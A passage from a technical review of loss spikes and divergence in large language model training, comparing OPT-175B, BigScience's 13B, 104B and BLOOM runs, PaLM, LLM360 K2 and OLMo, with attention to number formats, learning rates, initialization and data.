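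Lowering the clipping threshold to 0.3 limited the influence of extreme batches. AdamW's step doesn't change if every gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the lower threshold matters only because it shrinks some gradients more than others. A batch with a gradient norm of 3 counts for no more than a batch with a norm of 0.3. Clipping doesn't help with overflow, because the program skips the update before it reaches the clipping step.

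Resetting the loss scale had mixed results. If the scale had simply drifted too low, returning it to a normal value should have been enough. Where the reset failed, the model was probably still producing values that overflowed. The divergences may therefore have had more than one cause.

The switch to SGD is a good example of what a technical report can leave out. SGD moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, without AdamW's division by the recent size of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues write only that optimization "plateaued quickly", and a reader might conclude that SGD can't train a model like this. At Stanford, Zhang explained what had actually happened. The engineers first tried to imitate SGD inside AdamW, whose step is

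α · m′ / (√v′ + ε)

The OPT-175B team tried to make Adam take the same steps as SGD. They meant to set β₁ to 0, which makes m′ equal to the current gradient g, and they set ε to 100, which is so large that √v′ no longer matters. With the learning rate α also multiplied by 100, the step becomes 100α · g / 100 = α · g, as in SGD. But β₁ was not actually 0 in runs 12.35 to 12.40, so the team discarded all their results. Run 12.41 used real SGD, but a bug removed the intended weight decay, and the learning rate was probably too low.

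The learning rate may have been much too low for SGD. AdamW moves a parameter by up to about one learning rate per step. With a typical gradient entry of at most 0.0000007, SGD at the same learning rate would move it over a million times less. Progress would stall at that rate even if SGD suited the model well. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AdamW contributed to the instability.

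The Megatron upgrade might be the most useful change for finding the cause. Two versions of the same library should compute the same function, so if the newer one lowered the activation norms, a rounding problem or a bug in the older one may have been raising them. But the upgrade could also have changed a default setting, and the paper gives no before-and-after figures.

### Excluding parts of the Pile

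The team had also considered stability when it chose the training data. The Pile is a public collection of text from many sources, and Meta used eight of its parts, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, patents and film subtitles. Zhang and colleagues write that they dropped the parts that increased the risk of instability, measured by their tendency to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, "or were otherwise deemed unsuitable".

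Because of that last phrase, readers can't tell which parts caused spikes and which the team dropped for other reasons. It is also unclear how well a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model applies to one about 135 times larger. The announcement of a talk about OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments as a topic. The large model still diverged with the exclusions in place. It might have diverged more often with the full Pile, but the team never trained it on the excluded text to compare.

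The test does show where the gradient norm is most useful. Training a small model on one source of text at a time takes little compute, and if the gradient norm spikes with one source but not another, that suggests the data is the cause. The same spike would have been much harder to trace in the full run, because each batch mixed all the sources.

### FP16, the learning rate or the code

The instability in run 12 looks structural. It came back with the same signals after many restarts over several weeks, which hardware faults or unlucky batches don't easily explain. It is unclear from the sources which lasting property caused it.

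FP16 is the main suspected cause of the instabilities. According to Teague's notes, the loss scale often collapsed before they occurred. The team also used FP16 more aggressively than most. They kept AdamW's running averages in 32-bit precision but stored the parameters themselves in FP16, without the usual 32-bit master copy. A typical parameter in OPT-175B started at around 0.006, where neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.000004 apart. An update of 0.00012 therefore registers, but any change below about 0.000002 is rounded away, so the parameter loses its smaller updates at the final learning rate of 0.00003.

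According to Teague, by December 2022 Zhang regarded the decision not to use BF16 as an oversight. Zhang's opinion was informed by weeks of work on the problem, but the team had not trained the model in BF16 to test it. BF16 would have removed the overflows and the need for a loss scale. It would not have stopped activations from growing if the learning rate was driving them up, and its coarser spacing would have worsened the rounding of small updates unless the team also added a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

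GPT-3 gives some reason to doubt that FP16 caused OPT-175B's trouble. Huawei Ascend lists GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, as an FP16 model too, so the format doesn't rule out a successful run at this size. But OpenAI has not published a logbook for GPT-3, and it may have had similar trouble. PaLM, which Google trained in BF16, also had loss spikes.

The learning rate is the other obvious possible cause, since OPT-175B started at twice GPT-3's rate and training became manageable only after the team cut the rate. But training still needed further cuts after the rate reached GPT-3's in run 12.42. By then, weeks of training at higher rates might already have damaged the model, or some other fault might have lowered the rate it could tolerate.

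Meta's 66-billion-parameter model complicates both explanations. Zhang said it needed several restarts and was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter model, although it was less than half the size and had a peak learning rate a third lower. If size or learning rate had been the main cause, the smaller model should have been easier to train. A fault in the code or number format the two models shared would fit better, but would not explain why the smaller model was less stable. With only one run of each, the difference could also be chance. When asked at Stanford at what size training becomes unstable, Zhang guessed about 70 billion parameters but said she wasn't sure.

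The team did not try to separate these causes. Teague records that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate. Zhang told the Stanford audience that she knew no good way, other than trial and error, to tell a bug from a bad setting or a hardware fault. Zhang and colleagues say they could not fully test their mid-run changes without drastically increasing the computing budget.

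A useful test would have been to resume training twice from a checkpoint shortly before a divergence, with the same data and learning rate, once in FP16 and once in BF16. If the activation norm had grown in both copies, the number format would not have been the root cause, but if only the FP16 copy had diverged, the format probably would have been. Running each copy for three days on all 992 GPUs would have taken six days, when the whole run needed 33 and the team was already short of time.

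Marin later ran a test of this kind on a different problem. The loss began to rise in the final phase of training one of its models, and the team suspected the output layer, which computes a score for each token. In *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the team compares runs that were identical except for z-loss, a small penalty that keeps those scores from drifting. The output layer's gradient exploded and the loss later rose only in the run without the penalty. The problem appeared only once the learning rate was low enough, so lowering the learning rate, which had kept OPT-175B going, would not have worked there.

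## The BigScience runs: from 13B and 104B parameters to BLOOM

BigScience switched from FP16 to BF16, a change that OPT-175B's team never tested. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2021, spent the autumn failing to train a 104-billion-parameter one, and then trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM between March and July 2022. BLOOM's training went far more smoothly than OPT-175B's, but BigScience had changed much more than the number format.

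The engineers kept chronicles of their problems and copied the raw logs to a public website every hour. The front page of BigScience's code repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, includes a short script that let anyone follow the 13B run as it trained.

### A spike in the 13B run

The 13B model was about 22 billion tokens into a planned 300 billion when its loss jumped. The training program printed a line every ten iterations, or training steps:

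| Iteration | Loss | Loss scale | Gradient norm | Skipped iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,030 | 2.77 | 32,768 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,040 | 2.77 | 65,536 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,050 | 7.34 | 8,192 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,060 | 8.72 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,070 | 7.65 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,090 | 6.85 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |

The typical probability the model gave the correct token fell from about 6% to less than 0.02%. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so at 8.72 the model had lost most of its ability to predict text.

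The loss took about 500 iterations to recover, or roughly three hours of training and a billion tokens. A second spike, half as high, came a little later and recovered quickly. The engineers discussed possible causes without finding a definite one and recorded no change to the run. By iteration 33,240 the loss was 2.72, lower than before the spike. Rolling back would not have saved much time. Scheduled checkpoints were 1,500 iterations apart, and the last one before the spike was probably at 28,500, so the run would have had to repeat about 550 iterations.

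The spike looks transient, since the loss recovered without intervention. But there was no second copy of the run without the spike, so nobody could measure whether it left a small lasting effect. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows a loss curve from the 13B run with many spikes, some very high, although the chronicle describes only two. The engineers apparently stopped recording them once they knew the model would recover. A persistent feature of the training recipe may have caused the spikes without ever doing enough damage to stop the run.

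### The faulty gradient-norm field

The gradient norms of zero in the table cannot be right. A norm of zero would mean that every entry of the gradient was zero and the model had nothing to learn from, but the field also showed 0.000 before the spike, when training was going well.

The log's count of skipped iterations, zero, is also wrong. The program skips an update each time it halves the loss scale. The scale fell from 65,536 to 8,192 and then to 4,096, which takes four halvings, so the program skipped at least four updates in 20 iterations.

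The zeros probably appeared because BigScience's program combined two libraries. Megatron-LM printed the log, but error messages from a later crash show that it called DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training on many processors, to run each training step. If DeepSpeed didn't return the norm and the count, Megatron-LM would have printed zeros for both.

The loss scale did work, and it gives a rough substitute for the missing norm. The largest gradient value that fits in FP16 is about 2 at a scale of 32,768, 8 at 8,192, and 16 at 4,096. Just before the spike, the run was stable at 32,768, so no value exceeded 2. During the spike, it overflowed at 8,192 and then held at 4,096, so the largest value was between 8 and 16, at least four times higher than before. An overflow in the forward pass is a less likely explanation, because the scale would then have kept falling.

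Later in the run the field began to show numbers, but they were enormous. At iteration 43,680 the gradient norm was 17,224.723 and the loss scale was 131,072. For comparison, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the project's notes on BLOOM, includes a log line with a norm of 0.132. The 13B figure makes sense if the program recorded the norm before dividing the gradients by the loss scale:

17,224.723 / 131,072 = 0.131

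The near match with BLOOM is a coincidence, since the two models differ in size, data and number format. But 0.131, unlike 17,225, is a plausible norm for a healthy run.

The chronicle has no comment on the number, so it is an inference that the field was not unscaled. DeepSpeed's code history offers some support. *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, the change that added BF16 support to the library, lists "Unscale grad norm" and "Fix grad norm scaling" among its steps. DeepSpeed's developers evidently had to deal with this kind of error, though the entries don't show that it affected the version BigScience used for the 13B run. The mistake is easy to make, and PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples* tells developers to unscale gradients before inspecting them.

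Anyone with the raw log can test the inference. If the field held the scaled norm, its value should double or halve whenever the loss scale does, apart from ordinary noise.

A norm recorded this way could hide a rise in the true gradient norm. In the spike above, the loss scale fell 16-fold, so if the true norm had risen tenfold, the recorded norm would have fallen by more than a third. An operator who watched only that curve might have thought the gradients were shrinking.

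Similar errors have appeared since, and some have affected training itself, because clipping uses the norm. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* corrected a miscalculation that arose when several GPUs shared the work of a layer. The program should add up the parts of the gradient that the GPUs hold separately and count the parts they all hold only once, but it had applied a single rule to groups that contained both kinds. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* corrected a norm that was too small. The program had processed each batch in several portions but kept only the first portion's gradients when it copied them to main memory.

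A gradient norm is therefore reliable only if the code that computes it is correct. The 13B log also shows that operators can catch a wrong norm by comparing it with another signal that should move with it, such as the loss scale.

### The 104B experiments

BigScience began its 104B experiments to find instability before it trained its final model, and it didn't plan to finish the run. According to *Train 8*, the project's notes on these experiments, the engineers had heard that they could provoke instability with either very many layers or very wide ones, and they chose width. Their first design had 32 layers and used vectors of 16,384 numbers in each, so the ratio of width to number of layers was 512, compared with the usual 150 to 200.

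The engineers saved a checkpoint every 300 iterations and began logging every iteration, so that if the loss jumped they could look up the text the model had just read. But at the full batch size, each iteration covered 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Even if they knew the exact iteration of a spike, they would still have the equivalent of dozens of books to search.

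The model failed repeatedly, with the loss either spiking and never recovering or drifting upwards without a spike. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports that rewinding to an earlier checkpoint usually led to another failure later. Bekman and Foreman show a series of restarts that each got a little further before diverging, much as happened in AI2's unpublished 70B run.

**Initialization.** The biggest early improvement came from smaller starting parameters. Megatron-LM drew them at random with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.02. The 104B model could not get past its first few thousand iterations until the team changed this, according to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*. The new value came from the formula

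σ = √(2 / (5h))

where h is the width of the model. *lessons learned*, BigScience's summary of the experiments, gives the result for h = 11,600 as 0.00587, which the team rounded to 0.006. The figure of 11,600 shows that the engineers had given up the extra-wide design by then. A model of that width needs about 64 layers to reach 104 billion parameters, which brings the ratio back to a normal 180 or so.

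The default σ of 0.02 suited small models but was increasingly too large for wider ones. Many of the numbers that a layer computes are sums of h products, each an input times a parameter. If the inputs have a variance of 1 and the parameters are independent, the sum has a variance of hσ². With the default, this variance is 0.4 for a model of width 1,000, but 2.0 for the 13B model's width of 5,120, 4.6 at 11,600 and 6.6 at 16,384. The formula keeps it at 0.4 for any width.

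The formula leaves out the number of layers, n, because the framework handles depth separately, by dividing σ by √(2n) for the last matrix in each attention and feed-forward block. This keeps the blocks' combined output from growing as layers accumulate.

The problem at the start of training was structural by the two-part test because it returned on every attempt until the team changed one identified property, the size of the initialization. But failures continued later in training, so either the model had a second fault or the smaller initialization had only delayed the first.

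**Embedding normalization.** The team then added a layer normalization directly after the embedding table. Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation s:

y = a · (x − μ) / s + b

where a and b are learned. However large the entries in the embedding table become, the vector that enters the first layer has a controlled size. The idea came from bitsandbytes, a library that includes an embedding layer of this type. BigScience Workshop reports that it significantly improved stability, though it also made the model worse at zero-shot tasks, which a model performs without examples or further training.

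The embedding normalization layer has its own parameters, so the engineers could add it only at the start of a run. Operators therefore have to decide whether to use it before they know whether they need it, whereas they can lower the learning rate in the middle of a failing run.

BigScience also measured parts of the model separately. Its *tr8b-104B-debug6* has a 20.9-megabyte file of metrics for a single module, timestamped 30 November 2021, in a folder named after the embedding normalization. The file has no commentary, so it shows that BigScience recorded these measurements but not that anyone watched them.

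**Learning rate.** Halving the peak learning rate from 0.00006 to 0.00003 also helped, but the loss still had a huge spike at around iteration 11,500 and took about 2,000 iterations to recover. The team paused this attempt, experiment 11, and tried other approaches. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* contains 22 metric files for it, dated 18 October to 1 November 2021. Six of them, created within about five minutes on 23 October, are only 40 bytes each. The job presumably started and failed six times in a row, but the files don't record the cause.

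When a run became unstable, the BigScience engineers could roll back and skip the text around the failure. One example in their notes skips 400 iterations. They also tried new random seeds, which usually moved the problem to a different point in training. If a few bad batches had been responsible, reordering or skipping the data should have worked more often. Poor text spread throughout the training set could still have contributed, because neither method would have removed all of it.

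The team also tried a longer warmup and a curriculum that began with short sequences. They rearranged the attention multiplication to avoid overflow, as OPT-175B's team did in run 11.10. According to BigScience Workshop, changes to Adam's constants, weight decay and gradient clipping did not help stability. *Train 8* notes that lowering Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 made training faster. The two findings are compatible because a setting can speed up learning without preventing divergence.

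### Bekman's three classes of spike

Stas Bekman, an engineer on the BigScience runs, later sorted loss spikes by how well the model recovered. His classes, as set out in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, are:

- **Fast recovering.** The loss soon returns to its earlier level and training continues as before. Bekman's example is the 13B run.
- **Slow recovering.** The loss returns, but only after a long period. His example is from IDEFICS-80B, and experiment 11's 2,000-iteration recovery would fit here too.
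- **Not fully recovering.** The loss begins to fall but never gets back to its earlier level. In one 104B attempt, it then started to diverge.

He treats divergence without a spike as a separate pattern.

These classes have no numerical boundaries. The 13B model recovered from its spike in 500 iterations and BLOOM recovered in 200, so "fast" covers at least that range. An operator can classify a spike only after seeing what follows. When the 13B loss was at 8.72, the curve looked much as it might have at the start of a permanent failure. The classes are still useful for deciding how long to wait. In the 104B experiments, a huge spike sometimes disappeared after 2,000 iterations, but more often the model never recovered, so waiting was less likely to work there than in the 13B run.

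Bekman usually attributes spikes to a pocket of bad data, caused by poor shuffling or by website junk that cleaning didn't remove. He also writes that an engineer who examines the batch before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, since the trouble often begins many steps earlier. The theory is therefore hard to test, because a normal-looking batch isn't evidence against it. He calls most of his explanations educated guesses.

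### BLOOM and the changes behind it

BLOOM started training on 11 March 2022 and finished its first pass through the data on 28 June. It trained on 366 billion tokens and had one loss spike, from which it recovered in 200 steps, or about six hours at the full batch size. BigScience Workshop writes that the run needed less human intervention than comparable projects, citing OPT-175B. The run's longer stoppages came from full disks and a software fault that made the program hang.

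The table lists the main differences from the 104B experiments, along with two settings that stayed the same.

| | 104B experiments | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 | BF16, with gradients added up in 32-bit |
| Processors | NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA A100 |
| Text | One language, with a lot of junk | 46 natural and 13 programming languages, cleaned and deduplicated |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | 250,680 tokens |
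| Width | 16,384, later 11,600 | 14,336 |
| Initialization (σ) | 0.02, later 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| Embedding normalization | In later attempts | From the start |
| Token positions | Learned vectors | ALiBi, which lowers attention scores between distant tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006, halved in experiment 11 | 0.00006 |
| Clipping threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 |

BLOOM trained with almost no instability, so this combination of settings can work for a model of its size, but one run can't show which of the changes were necessary. The learning rate is the easiest to assess because BLOOM used the same peak rate that had caused trouble in the smaller 104B model. That rate was therefore not too high for every model of this size, though it may have been too high for the 104B recipe.

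BigScience's own accounts emphasize different reasons why the 104B runs failed and BLOOM succeeded. BigScience Workshop suggests FP16 as a possible cause of the 104B failures, but also writes that BF16 "proved to solve the instability problem". Bekman and Foreman name FP16 and poor data as the main obstacles, and partly credit embedding normalization for BLOOM's success. *tr11 176B ML* calls the initialization crucial. ALiBi is another candidate, since BigScience Workshop found that it made training smoother.

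FP16 can't fully explain the 104B model's instability. The 13B model trained on 300 billion tokens in FP16 and recovered from its spikes. BigScience also trained five smaller versions of BLOOM in FP16, with up to 7.1 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens each. FP16 may still have become dangerous at a larger scale, where a few extreme values are enough to cause an overflow. But adding embedding normalization to the 104B model reduced its instability while it was still training in FP16.

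The evidence that the data was at fault is weaker. BigScience's accounts don't describe a large run in which the team changed only the text, and BLOOM's data differed from the 104B model's in language and vocabulary as well as cleanliness. Training the 104B model on the cleaner text with everything else unchanged would have been a useful test.

The team could not run the equivalent test for BF16 on the original hardware, because V100s don't support the format. On the A100s, BF16 required a pre-release version of PyTorch, because the release available at the time could not exchange BF16 numbers between processors. It also required a branch of DeepSpeed not yet merged into the main code. That branch accumulated gradients in 32-bit numbers, so even the switch to BF16 combined a wider numeric range with more precise gradient addition.

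OPT-175B's team also had A100s, but comparing OPT-175B with BLOOM doesn't isolate the effect of the number format either, because OPT-175B had twice the peak learning rate and no normalization after the embedding.

BigScience kept embedding normalization in BLOOM even though it reduced performance on zero-shot tasks. The team acknowledges that BF16 may have made the normalization unnecessary, since they had tested its effect on stability only in FP16. To find out, they would have had to train a second large model from scratch without the normalization, and BLOOM alone had used more than a million GPU-hours.

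## Spikes traced to data or initialization: PaLM, LLM360 K2 and OLMo

PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, had roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes. Google's engineers rolled back training and skipped some text, as BigScience had sometimes done. To look for the cause of the spikes, they also checked what happened when they trained the model on the skipped text later, which took less compute than training a second model.

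### PaLM's replay test

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe what Google did:

1. After a spike, restart from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it began.
2. Skip about 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had read just before and during the spike. The spike did not return.
3. Feed the skipped batches to the model afterwards. This didn't cause a spike either.

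The spike apparently occurred only when the model read certain text while the model and optimizer were in a certain state. The second result alone would suggest that the skipped text was bad, but the third shows that the text did not cause a spike in every state of the model. By the time the model read it again, the parameters and the optimizer's running averages had changed.

A stronger test would also rerun from the same checkpoint without skipping any data, to show whether restarting alone prevents the spike.

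*K2-Horizon* describes many such reruns of the K2 Team's largest model. In one case the loss rose roughly twentyfold, from 0.9 to 18, around step 199,555, so the team went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between that step and step 199,542. The engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the model passed these steps without a spike. It did so again in four later restarts from step 199,500.

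The team does not mention skipping any text, so the model probably read the same batches each time. If so, the checkpoint from step 199,500 was part of the cause, because retraining the 3,500 steps before it was enough to avoid the spike. One attempt in six succeeded, which also suggests that the reruns were not numerically identical and that tiny differences could change the outcome.

The deeper rollback got the model past this spike, but new ones appeared within the next 1,000 steps. At the last of these, the program reloaded one checkpoint more than 40 times, and training got through only after a rollback of another 500 steps. PaLM's history looks similar. Skipping text got the model past individual spikes, but more followed.

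### The same text in different models

K2-Horizon is also a natural experiment on the role of text. The team trained four of its models on the same 22 trillion tokens, and in each of two pairs, both models received the same batch at every step.

| Pair | Model | Peak learning rate | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7B | 0.0004 | 226 |
| A | 36B mixture-of-experts | 0.0004 | 33 |
| B | 7B | 0.0003 | 509 |
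| B | 32B | 0.00015 | 105 |

These counts include spikes on branches that the team later discarded. The counts within the two pairs differ by factors of about seven and five, but they should have been similar if the text alone determined when a model spiked. The learning rate might explain some of the gap in pair B, but it can't explain the gap in pair A, where the models had the same rate but different architectures.

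Some text could still make spikes more likely in every model. Someone could test this by checking in the published logs whether the mixture-of-experts model's 33 spikes fall at the same steps as the 3.7B model's spikes more often than expected by chance.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested batch skipping in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They used a very high learning rate to provoke spikes in a 162-million-parameter model. Whenever a batch had an extreme loss, they skipped it and restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but this only postponed the spikes. In another test, two runs differed only in their random seed, and only one spiked.

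They also looked at the worst prediction during a spike. The text ended in "Command", and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model's loss on that token was 610, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Neither text is unusual enough to explain a loss of 610, so the fault was in how the model had come to respond to one context.

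Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well. A filter that hides spikes can also discard text the model needs.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to PaLM. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.15 in the token-skipping test, about 1,000 times that of the largest K2-Horizon model, and they went back only a step or two. PaLM's engineers went back about 100 steps, which may have taken the model out of the dangerous state.

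*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) similarly attributes loss spikes in Ling, a 300-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, to interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer. When the loss spikes, the training program skips the update and returns the text to a random later batch. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate for that step. Returning the text makes sense only if it is usually harmless at another time. The paper reports a better loss curve with the two remedies combined, so the improvement doesn't show how much each one helped.

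### How Adam could start a spike

Molybog and colleagues, a team at Meta that included some of OPT-175B's engineers, proposed a way for ordinary text to set off a spike. Their theory depends on the tiny constant ε in Adam's step, m / (√v + ε), where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. The team set ε to 10⁻⁸. According to the theory, a spike develops as follows:

1. The gradients in one of the model's early layers shrink far below ε. The constant then dominates the denominator, and the layer's parameters almost stop moving.
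2. Because the parameters hardly move, and because large batches average out most of the noise, the layer's gradients become nearly the same from one step to the next. The ratio m / √v approaches +1 or −1 for each parameter. Without ε, every parameter would take a full-sized step.
3. The other layers keep changing. Eventually a batch arrives that calls for a change in the early layer and lifts its gradients above ε. The layer's parameters all start taking large steps at once.
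4. These steps increase the loss, which makes the next gradients larger still.
5. The gradients become large but erratic. They stop agreeing from step to step, the updates shrink, and the loss usually falls back.

If a parameter's gradient has long been 10⁻¹⁰, its step is about 0.01 learning rates. A single batch that produces a gradient of 10⁻⁷ raises the step to about 0.31 learning rates, more than 30 times as large. Gradient clipping would probably not prevent this, because both gradients are tiny compared with the model's total gradient norm.

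The theory would explain PaLM's replay test. Skipping the batch in the third stage removes the trigger. When the same batch arrives later, the early layer may no longer be in the dangerous state, so even a jump in its gradient would not start a chain reaction.

Molybog and colleagues compared models of 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The largest had severe spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones, and the two smallest had none. In the largest, four layers had gradient norms well below ε. The early layers' gradients rose one step before the loss did, while those of most other layers fell. The whole model's gradient norm also rose during the spike, but only per-layer measurements could show where the rise began. The two smallest models never developed the clustering of ratios near +1 and −1.

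The evidence has gaps. The larger models also had more layers and bigger batches, though the theory predicts that both would matter. The ratios sometimes clustered and spread out again without any spike. The theory also can't explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

Molybog and colleagues' explanation of why the large updates increase the loss includes a doubtful step. They argue that a random vector with many entries is almost at right angles to the vector of its signs, so the update would hardly point downhill. This is wrong for normally distributed entries, where the cosine of the angle is √(2/π), or about 0.8, however many entries there are. The claim can hold if a few entries are much larger than the rest. Otherwise the updates would point broadly downhill and would have to increase the loss by overshooting.

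Molybog and colleagues blame Adam because they consider it the only element common to all large training runs at the time. But PaLM used a modified version of Adafactor, a related optimizer, so if the theory applies to PaLM, the cause must be something the two optimizers share. Molybog and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the theory would require a comparison with a different kind of optimizer, such as SGD. OPT-175B's failed attempt to switch to SGD doesn't provide that comparison.

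### Two long spikes in LLM360 K2

LLM360 K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the project that later produced K2-V2 and K2-Horizon. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, divide its spikes into benign and malignant, and most were benign. The benign spikes usually came with large gradient norms, and the team thinks clipping at 1.0 kept the resulting updates too small to do real harm.

The run had two major malignant spikes. Such a spike could last more than 100 steps, and some gradient norms during it were small. Clipping would not have reduced those gradients, so they could have updated the model at full strength while its predictions were poor. The team's evaluations showed that these spikes damaged the model, so the engineers rolled back each time. An operator who read a falling gradient norm as recovery could have let such a spike continue.

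The K2-V2 team kept this distinction. According to *K2-V2*, the team's monitor rolled back training only for wide spikes, which had sometimes hurt the model's results on other tasks. It ignored narrow spikes because every restart uses computing time.

Before each rollback in LLM360 K2, the engineers let training continue for a few steps and saved the damaged model. They published these checkpoints separately, and also released the exact order of the training text and 120 of the 360 ordinary checkpoints from the main stage of training. Other researchers could use these to try a version of PaLM's test by training checkpoints from different points in the run on the text from a spike.

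The test would be only approximate. The public checkpoints are about 2,800 steps apart, so the nearest one could be long before the spike. They probably lack the optimizer's state too. Liu and colleagues report that each checkpoint is more than 100 gigabytes, which fits 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, and AdamW's two running averages would add about 520 gigabytes in 32-bit form. Without that state, a rerun would begin with fresh averages, but in Molybog's theory the old averages are part of the cause of the spike.

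The timing of spikes in the later models suggests that the learning rate may also have influenced them. In K2-V2, whose learning rate fell throughout training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. K2-Horizon's smallest model also had a falling rate, and 91% of its spikes came in that period. The other K2-Horizon models kept their peak rate to the end, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate was responsible. The models also differ in size and text, but bad text alone would not easily explain why spikes became rarer as the learning rate fell.

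### Fast spikes in the early OLMo models

AI2's engineers also saw a series of spikes while training one of the first OLMo models, but they kept the run going because the loss always recovered. *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a page of training charts for that model, briefly notes these "fast spikes". A companion OLMo-7B run had no such series, and the engineers later blamed the spikes on a bad random initialization.

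The note reports no test of this explanation. "Bad" could mean an unlucky draw of starting parameters or a poor rule for drawing them. An unlucky draw is possible, since Chen and colleagues saw spikes appear or disappear depending on the random seed. But AI2's later experiments, which changed the rule, provide stronger evidence.

The investigation began after OLMo-0424, a model from April 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems in that run. The gradient norm spiked often, and the larger spikes tended to come before spikes in the loss. The norm also grew slowly throughout training, and both kinds of spike became more frequent as it grew. The same symptoms had accompanied the failure of AI2's 70-billion-parameter run. In AI2's experiments, larger models spiked more often.

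The team tested possible fixes by comparing runs with and without them. For some fixes, it reported a spike score, the percentage of steps at which a logged value jumps far from its recent average.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore long stretches of repeated text | Far fewer gradient spikes, but not zero |
| New initialization | Spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03 |
| Normalize layer outputs and add QK-Norm | Spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 |
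| Stop weight decay on embeddings | Spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092 |
| Lower AdamW's ε | Lower and steadier gradient norm |
| Replace layer normalization with RMSNorm | No difference |

The starting scores differ because the team used different baselines, so the table can't be used to rank the fixes.

### Repeated text

AI2's engineers often found the same short sequence of tokens repeated many times in the batches where spikes occurred. The BigScience engineers, by contrast, found that the batch before a spike usually looked normal. A plausible explanation is that repeated text produces similar prediction errors at many positions, so their gradients add up, whereas the gradients from varied text partly cancel.

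Walsh and colleagues found that the link was unreliable, in three ways:

- A sequence that caused a spike in a larger model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data.
- A sequence that caused a spike with the data in one order might not cause one after reshuffling.
- A sequence associated with a spike also appeared in batches that caused no trouble.

PaLM's replay test gave the same result for whole batches. Here the engineers could also identify the kind of text involved, so they could remove it from the whole dataset instead of only skipping the batches around a spike. Their filter discards any document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 times or more. The training program also detects such sequences as it loads the data and excludes them from the loss.

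The team tested this safeguard by comparing the gradient norms of two runs, one with it and one without. The safeguard eliminated many of the spikes, which shows that repeated text caused them, but the remaining spikes must have had another trigger. The safeguard had no effect on the slow growth of the gradient norm that accompanied the increase in spikes, so repeated text did not explain that growth.

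### Initialization

The old initialization's worst effects had taken about 2 trillion tokens to appear in a 7-billion-parameter model, far too long for a routine test, so the team built a baseline that spiked quickly, mainly by shortening the warmup. This run soon became unstable with the old initialization but had no loss spikes with the new one. The team saw the same benefit at other model sizes and training lengths. The model learned slightly more slowly with the new initialization, and the team compensated by adjusting other settings.

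The old rule made the starting parameters smaller in later layers. For the matrices that produce each layer's output, the standard deviation was

1 / √(2 · d · l)

where d is the model's width and l is the layer's number. With the 7B model's width of 4,096, this gives about 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the 32nd. The new rule uses 0.02 for every parameter in every layer.

BigScience had stabilized its 104B model by going in the opposite direction, lowering the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.006. The two results are compatible because BigScience's model was nearly three times as wide, so 0.02 produced much larger sums inside each layer. OLMo 2 also normalizes the output of its layers, which limits the harm from large initial weights.

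AI2 also checked the rule without training anything. The researchers passed 50 documents through newly initialized models and measured how much the activations and gradients grew or shrank between the first and last layers:

λ = (1 / number of layers) · ln(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖)

Here v and v′ are the average vectors at the first and last layers. A λ of 0 means the vector's size stays the same. In a 32-layer model, a λ of 0.1 means it grows about 25-fold, and a λ of −0.1 means it shrinks to 4% of its original size. The new initialization kept λ closer to 0 at every width the researchers tested. This supports the result of the training runs, and the measurement takes a tiny fraction of their computing time.

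The test with the shortened warmup is good evidence that the old rule was a structural fault, because the team changed one identified thing and the loss spikes stopped. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong at 2 trillion tokens, because a short warmup may cause a different failure from the one that develops slowly in a normal run.

### Normalization and z-loss

OLMo-0424 normalized the vector that entered each attention or feed-forward block. OLMo 2 normalizes what comes out:

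h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

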